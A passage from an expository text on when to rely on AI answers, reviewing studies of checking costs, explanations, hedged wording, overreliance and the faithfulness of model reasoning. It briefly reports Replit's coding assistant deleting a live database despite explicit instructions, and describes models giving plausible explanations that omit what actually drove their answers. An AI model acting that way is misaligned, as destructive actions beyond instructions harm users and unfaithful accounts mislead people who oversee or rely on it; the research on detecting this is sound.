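Software can do part of the work of checking each answer. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales. When the model answered directly from the documents it retrieved, 82.3% of its answers were right, but legal experts found a serious failure in 20.7% of its responses, such as a deadline without support in the cited law or a rule from the wrong jurisdiction. The researchers then added safeguards so that the final system chose applicable sources, checked its statements against them, and could ask for a missing fact, decline to answer or refer the tenant to someone else. Accuracy was about the same, at 84.0%, but serious failures fell to 5.7%, which is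 still 17 responses in 300. A stronger model might gain less from the same safeguards.

Judging answers one at a time cannot ensure that a model upholds every contract, however good the checks are. If a bank trusts a model not to discriminate against applicants by race, each refusal may come with a sensible reason, and the bias may appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions. When nobody can easily check an answer, the user has to estimate p from how often similar answers were right in the past. The fourth view then relies on a record of reliability, as the second view does, but for a particular kind of answer rather than the whole model.

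### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

People seldom know the four quantities exactly, but they can ask practical questions about them. The stakes determine L. If a missed deadline in the contract example cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the company could skip the $50 check only for answers more than 99.99% likely to be right. Showing that the error rate is that low would take many test cases, so when the stakes are high and checking is cheap, it usually makes sense to check every answer.

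Reversibility also affects L, because a mistake does less harm if someone can undo it. A doctor who starts a mild drug on a model's advice can stop it a week later, whereas removing a healthy kidney is permanent. Whether the check comes before the action also matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Reviewing the assistant's work at the end of the day could not have prevented the deletion.

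Checking an answer takes time and attention. A pharmacist can compare one drug list with a discharge letter in a few minutes, but may have 80 letters to check and catch fewer errors in the last than in the first. If a check takes as long as doing the task from scratch, the model has saved no time, although it may still help as a second opinion.

A user's expertise affects how many errors they catch when checking an answer. A housing lawyer may see at once that an answer relies on another state's law, whereas a tenant may find the citation reassuring. The same answer can therefore be reasonable for the lawyer to use but risky for the tenant. A doctor working outside her specialty is in a similar position to the tenant and should get someone else to check the answer or give more weight to the model's record in tests.

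A model's test record is useful only if the case at hand resembles the ones in the tests. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. So someone in Scotland who asks about a benefit that changed last month should put little weight on a chatbot's good results for older, UK-wide rules, and should look up the current Scottish rule.

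## Whether explanations help people judge advice from predictive models

In Ferrario and Loi's example, a dermatologist overrules a wrong diagnosis because she can see which pixels influenced it. Much of the case for explanations depends on whether they help people accept a system's advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, mostly with predictive models, which choose between a few options or estimate a number. The best-known experiments used old models, some of them simulated, but the results still matter because they concern how people respond to explanations.

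### How the experiments work

A researcher gives people a series of decisions for which she knows the right answers. Everyone sees the AI's advice, and a randomly chosen group also sees an explanation, such as the words in a text that most influenced the AI. She then counts how often each group follows the advice when it is right and how often when it is wrong.

If people estimate a number, she can measure how far they move towards the advice:

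weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If someone values an apartment at $1 million, sees the AI's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million, their weight of advice is 0.75.

Separate counts of how often users follow right and wrong advice matter because a total score can hide what the explanations did. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80, and users either follow its advice or give the opposite answer. Without explanations, they follow 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, and answer 74 questions correctly. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, and answer 79 correctly. The higher total hides that they also follow more wrong advice.

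| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice overridden (out of 20) | 10 | 7 |
| Right decisions (out of 100) | 74 | 79 |

The total has risen by five because users now follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. They catch seven of its 20 errors instead of ten, and they would have scored 80 by accepting all of the advice without reading anything. A researcher who looked only at the total would miss this and conclude that the explanations worked.

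The three extra missed errors may cost more than the eight fewer overrides of right advice save. Suppose that overriding right advice leads to an unnecessary $1,000 test, while following wrong advice leads to a complication that costs $5,000 to treat. Without explanations, users override right advice 16 times and follow wrong advice ten times, at a total cost of $66,000. With explanations, the figures are eight and 13, and the total cost is $73,000. The explanations raise the total cost whenever following wrong advice costs over 2.7 times as much as overriding right advice. Hospitals usually ask a doctor to review a model's output because she might catch its worst errors, so a higher total score could hide her failure to catch them.

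Some experiments can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was right, and acknowledges this limitation. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve their accuracy.

A similar difficulty arises when the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations could have improved the results in such a study just by persuading people to defer to the AI.

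### Whether people catch more mistakes

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to make deferring to it less useful. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition for each task. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, and a short written argument prepared by the researchers for the LSAT questions.

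On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than the AI alone. Adding highlights for the AI's chosen answer left accuracy about the same, at 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

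The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people found these mistakes easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to discourage blind agreement by highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Replacing the software's highlights with ones a person had chosen made no significant difference, so bad highlights were probably not the main problem.

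Rudin might expect such explanations to disappoint, since a separate program produced many of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested models that people could read directly. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added up amounts for features such as bathrooms and floor area. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others. Some could see the formula itself, while others saw only its prediction.

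In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they did not follow the predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula, even though following the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate.

The most troubling result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the amount added per bathroom, corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, and got the same result.

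This is evidence against assuming that people will notice a readable model's errors while using it, but much weaker evidence against reading through a model to find errors before anyone uses it. Caruana's team knew enough about pneumonia to recognise a bad rule, whereas these participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another.

A 2023 study of hospital clinicians by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, offers little support for the idea that professionals use explanations better than online workers do. The researchers showed clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician also judged two cases without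 any AI as a baseline, HealthDay (2023) reported.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw predictions and explanations from an ordinary model. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The 4.4-point gain can't be credited to the explanations alone, because it also includes the benefit of the predictions.

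*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study that separated the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of an explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the prediction, and finally with a map of the pixels that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

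### Reported trust and actual reliance

Explanations can make people find an AI more helpful without making their decisions more accurate. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, 57% of participants who saw only the AI's confidence on beer reviews said its assistance had helped them, compared with 70% of those who also saw highlights chosen by people, and a counterargument when the AI was unsure. The gap was similar for book reviews and LSAT questions, but on none of the three tasks were participants who saw these explanations significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

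In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in its predictions about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula. Both groups deviated from the predictions by the same amount. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found misplaced trust among data scientists, so technical training may not prevent it. Bansal and colleagues point out that this evidence came from people's ratings of their own trust. It raises concern about how experts form opinions of a model, but it does not measure how many wrong decisions they would make.

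### Getting people to check

People may miss a model's mistakes because they do not examine its explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

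Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three arrangements "cognitive forcing functions".

| Found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | Immediate advice and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
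| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think more than tripled their success rate, though they still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall success hardly changed, presumably because they also rejected more of the AI's correct advice. Whether forcing people to think is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm the AI's errors do. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong and to prefer the designs that left them more exposed to its errors. On average, the forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Everyone who received advice could also see an explanation, so the experiment shows the effect of the forcing but not of the explanations.

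Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' later experiments also suggest that people need help to notice what matters. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note to some participants' screens pointing out an apartment's unusual layout, which essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The researchers think the formula had overwhelmed people with detail and distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms.

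In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of being right, so an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

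In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not measurably in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Small mazes take little effort to solve anyway, but following a highlighted route through a large one is much easier than finding the way out alone. The route also made people more accurate on the large mazes.

The second study replaced the highlights with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but were harder to follow. People given the directions overrelied on the AI more than people shown the highlights, and about as much as people given no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed the AI's wrong advice. In another study, overreliance fell when the bonus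 for a right answer rose from one cent to 50 cents.

These results fit the rule for when an answer is worth checking. The highlights made answers easier to check, and the larger bonus made mistakes more costly. The results also agree with Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. But Vasconcelos and colleagues designed every wrong explanation to contain a visible error. A map of the pixels that influenced a diagnosis has no comparable error to spot, and it can point to the right part of a scan even when the diagnosis is wrong.

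### What the pooled results show

The result of a single experiment can depend on an unusual task, so researchers also combine results in meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

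On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made almost no difference to either comparison.

| Average Hedges' g | With explanations (142 results) | Without explanations (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

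Neither difference was statistically significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations. But the results varied widely, and differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 94% of the variation in the first comparison and 98% in the second. Some explanations may therefore help and others do harm, even though the average effect is near zero. The comparison is also mostly between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

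The same researchers published a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was significantly larger in studies with explanations.

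That finding does not overturn the earlier one. The new analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models, not simple predictive models. The researchers describe the result on explanations as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also report the association only for gains over people working without AI, and those gains could come from people following an accurate AI more often.

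Explanations have a small association with trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mainly of non-generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied considerably, with about 78% of the variation due to differences between the studies rather than chance. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. The correlation shows that people tend to report slightly more trust in systems they find more explainable, but it does not show whether those systems deserve that trust.

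*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases where people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

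### Where explanations helped, and what would make trust warranted

Explanations have improved some decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably made them more accurate. Together with the results from the large mazes, this suggests that explanations help most when people find the task hard to do alone. Some explanations, such as a highlighted route, help people find errors with little effort. But when an AI is much better than people at a task, even an uninformative explanation may improve their results by making them more willing to defer to the AI.

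An experiment can distinguish between these by counting how many wrong answers people accept. Suppose explanations in the invented example raised the share of right advice that users followed from 80% to 90% and lowered the share of wrong advice they followed from 50% to 35%. Users would then make 85 right decisions, compared with 80 for the AI alone, and catch 13 errors instead of 10. This would be strong evidence that explanations helped users judge the advice, particularly if the group without explanations had seen the AI's confidence.

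Another test is to replace real explanations with false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test of a system that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the patient features and the contributions that the system assigned to them, and did not tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. If clinicians find shuffled explanations as persuasive as real ones, the content of the explanations can't justify their trust.

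Even good results on both tests would show only that people can judge individual answers. To find out whether explanations make trust in the model more warranted, researchers could run Jacovi and colleagues' test, in which the model gets worse, with two groups. Only one group would receive explanations. If that group reduced its reliance more than the other, the explanations would have made its trust more sensitive to the model's quality. Jabbour and colleagues used a similar design, showing clinicians both ordinary and biased predictions, and found that explanations did not protect the clinicians from the biased ones.

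## How explanations from language models change what users believe

In most of the experiments above, the explanation came from a separate program or from the researchers. A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, and users usually get the explanation without asking. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is probably because models are trained on people's preferences, and people favour longer, more detailed responses. The explanation gives reasons to believe the answer, but these may have little to do with how the model arrived at it, and they are usually just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

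Many users don't distinguish between a model's explanation and how it actually reached its answer. Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its responses as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when a response cited sources or worked through a calculation step by step. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that view.

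### Arguments for right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of pilot participants had answered each question correctly. An invented model called Theta suggested an answer and was right half the time. Some answers came alone, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers generated the explanations with ChatGPT-4o and found the sources with Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the summer of 2024.

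| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. (People agreed with bare answers more often when they were wrong because the questions had surprising answers, so the wrong one often sounded more plausible. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.)

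People also thought Theta justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones, rating the justifications 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47. It also cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, from 65% to 28%.

A newer model, GPT-5.1, produced a similar pattern on a different task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it advised 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars as they judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Its advice was right 75% of the time, and its written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations, compared with 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations,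 compared with 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the most successful group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by following all of the advice.

Some participants also saw two separate assessments from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and the other on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree had almost no effect. A doctor who asks one model to assess a scan and then the patient's notes could be falsely reassured in the same way, since the model may make the same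 mistake in both assessments.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources had a better effect than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adding sources to a bare answer made people agree with Theta more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so reading them may not explain the whole difference.

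The sources were all real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources might do harm, because several participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources.

Whether a system should show sources with or without an explanation depends partly on how accurate it is. With Theta, which was right half the time, people did best with sources alone. Suppose people responded in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time. They would then be right 74.2% of the time with both, 72.1% with an explanation alone and 69.2% with sources alone. But of the ten wrong answers in every 100, they would accept 7.7 with both and 6.8 with sources alone. A hospital that cares most about catching serious errors might therefore prefer sources alone, despite the lower total. (In practice, people would probably learn to agree more often with a more accurate model.)

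Explanations may also lead people to look at evidence less. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts assessed claims and an AI system's verdicts on them, with the underlying evidence easy to open. Participants relied on the evidence in all conditions, but they used it less often when they also had a written explanation. They still turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Checking the evidence only in those cases is a sensible way to save time if people can spot a flawed explanation, but Theta's users rated the explanations for right and wrong answers almost identically.

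Wrong answers are easier to catch when their explanations contradict themselves, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their explanations will be better, but users will have fewer warnings when an answer is wrong.

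### Hedged wording

A model can also warn users by expressing doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI, and three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. The first of the three groups saw only plain answers. For the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

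| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges in the AI's answers significantly improved users' accuracy, but the effect of impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. People without AI were still the most accurate, and they finished faster. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. One reason may be that 93% of answers from people without AI drew on their own internet search, compared with 19% of answers from people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

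The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more cautious. People in the group with first-person hedges did their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This caution improved their accuracy overall because the AI was wrong so often. When the AI was wrong, people in this group were right 52.0% of the time if the answer was hedged and 43.6% if it was not. When the AI was right, they were right 89.2% of the time with a hedge and 92.2% without one. If these differences held for other models, random hedging would stop improving accuracy once a model was right about 74% of the time. To improve accuracy beyond that point, a model would have to hedge mainly on the answers it was likely to get wrong.

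First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw plain answers. A company that wants customers to return might therefore be reluctant to use hedges.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little. A model that writes "I'm sure it's" by default could therefore persuade most readers to accept an answer they would almost always have rejected if it had begun "I'm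 not sure, maybe it's".

### What readers infer about a model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Readers saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the paper's illustrative example, the model is 46% confident, but its explanation leaves a reader 95% confident.

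In experiments with 301 participants and three models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini), people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not convey it.

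In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that answers the model was unsure of began with an expression of doubt, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

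The overestimate may be a different size for current models. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. All three models are also old. The effect of length seems more likely to persist, because it depends on how people read. A long explanation looks like careful work, and from a human expert it often is, but a language model can produce one for any answer almost instantly. Matching the wording to the model's confidence would help only if that confidence was well calibrated.

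### Feeling understood

Users can also become less careful because of what happens before they see the answer. AI assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions first, which should make their answers more useful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users' vigilance. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with a short list of requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. For example, it might ask a participant who needed a smart lock fitted within a week whether they wanted to install it themselves. Each participant received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

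People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in a part it hadn't asked about. Seeing a correct detail about their preferences may have reassured them about the requirement next to it. The questions did not change how much they said they trusted the assistant in general.

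The faulty recommendations matched the preferences people had just expressed, so the experiment does not separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of receiving a personalised response. Users of real assistants experience both. The mistakes were also easy to check against the list of requirements, and 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. In a pilot with 21 people, only six noticed a broken requirement, and only one noticed a factual claim that contradicted the linked source.

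A hospital assistant that prompts for a patient's allergies before recommending a drug could make safer recommendations, but a doctor who sees that it takes allergies into account might be less likely to check the dose.

People's general beliefs about language models can also affect how carefully they read a model's answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a short video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. In their second study, with 604 participants, the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. The companion video made people more likely to believe that the models had mental capacities such as intentions.

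### Reasoning traces

Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and some products show users all or part of it. The experiments above tested explanations that accompany an answer, not chains of thought, but they suggest two opposite effects. A chain of thought gives readers more steps to inspect, so they may find a contradiction or an arithmetic mistake that a short explanation would have left out. But it is also longer, and length alone can make people more confident. The people who took ChatGPT's step-by-step calculations as a record of its reasoning might find a chain of thought even more convincing.

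A reasoning trace should help most when readers can check each step themselves, as they can with a route through a maze. A pharmacist can check a dose calculation line by line, and a multiplication error is a good reason to reject the dose even if the trace does not describe how the model actually reached its answer. A tenant who reads two pages of legal reasoning may only be able to judge whether it sounds competent. To find out whether traces do more to help readers catch errors or to make answers sound convincing, researchers would have to compare a trace with a short explanation of the same answer.

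### Preference and performance

People strongly prefer written explanations to highlighted words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three measures of an explanation: whether people find it understandable, whether it helps them achieve their goal, and whether it matches the model's actual decision process. An explanation can do very well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

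*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 166 people compared two kinds of explanation for why a system had labelled a product review genuine or fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a list of reasons written by a language model. On a scale from −2 (strong preference for highlighting) to +2 (strong preference for the written reasons), the average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. These are large differences, but the researchers did not measure whether people got better at spotting fake reviews.

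There is good reason to doubt that the ratings reflect better judgement. People's ratings of trust and of help with the decision were almost perfectly correlated (0.96), so both may mostly reflect a general liking for the written version. The researchers had also told the language model to make its explanations convincing and trustworthy. They designed the explanations around signs of fakery that ten people had mentioned in interviews, such as excessive detail and a promotional tone. Some of those people admitted that the signs had misled them, including one who had believed a fake review because it was in plain English. An explanation that appeals to a user's own rule of thumb will probably seem sensible to them even when the rule fails.

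The written reasons could still be more useful than the highlights, since highlighted words say little about whether a review is fake.

### What the remedies cost

Several changes to what users see have reduced overreliance, but some take time or make the system less attractive.

| Change | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding sources to an answer that already has an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Agreement with wrong answers fell from 82.8% to 76.9% | About 13 extra seconds for each right answer and 23 for each wrong one |
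| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8% when half of the AI's answers were wrong | No significant change in time, but people were less willing to use the system |
| A video presenting language models as machines (Chen and colleagues) | Less reliance on inconsistent answers | Less than five minutes, once |

In their review of earlier experiments, Martin-Boyle and colleagues, who built the PaperTrail interface, report that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. They also report that highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduces overreliance, but often slows users down and does not reliably make their reliance more appropriate.

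The figures on sources and hedges come from models of 2023 and 2024, with answers that were wrong half the time. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to catch. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with explanations, 900 of them right, and people respond to added sources as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They would spend about four more hours in total and reject about six more of the 100 wrong answers, or one for every 40 minutes of extra work. That would not be worthwhile for trivia questions, but it would be if the six errors were dangerous drug doses. A hospital could make better use of staff time by asking staff to open the sources only for answers that affect treatment, or for the kinds of question that the model most often gets wrong.

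## Whether a model's account of its own reasoning is accurate

The experiments so far measured how explanations affected people, not whether the explanations were accurate. If a doctor trusts an answer because of the reasons a model gives, her trust is justified only if she would have trusted the answer less had the model reasoned worse. If the model would have given the same plausible reasons after copying the answer from a careless referral letter, its explanation can still lead her to trust the answer, but it doesn't justify that trust.

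Much of the dispute over trust depends on how often a model's account of its own reasoning is inaccurate. Nobody can read a foundation model the way a judge can read Rudin's three rules, so for people who think trust requires understanding, the model's written reasoning is the easiest substitute. If that reasoning is often inaccurate, they need another way to see how the model works, or they have to rely on tests of its answers instead.

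### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to admit a patient with chest pain. She pastes in the notes, which include a consultant's remark that the patient can probably go home. The model recommends discharge and cites a normal heart tracing and a normal blood test. Both results are in the notes and are good reasons for discharge. But when she deletes the consultant's remark and asks again, the model recommends admission.

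The first explanation was plausible but not faithful, because it left out the remark that determined the model's answer. If the model had written that it was following the consultant, its explanation would have been faithful but much less persuasive, and the doctor would have known that the answer was not an independent second opinion.

The same problem arose earlier with image classifiers. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of highlighting the pixels that influence a classifier, much like the map in Ferrario and Loi's dermatology example. They replaced the numbers the classifier had learned in training, called weights, with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A map of what the classifier had learned should then have changed completely, and some did, but others barely changed. Those maps still traced the outlines of objects in the picture,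 so they looked sensible to a person but revealed nothing about the classifier.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test a language model's explanations by adding a clue to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Randomizing the model's weights wouldn't work as a test because the model would write gibberish.

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B. She then asks it again with a clue that points to another answer, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is C. She keeps only the cases where the model switches to C, and infers that the clue caused the switch, since nothing else in the question changed. She then reads the model's chain of thought to see whether it gives the clue as a reason. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it does.

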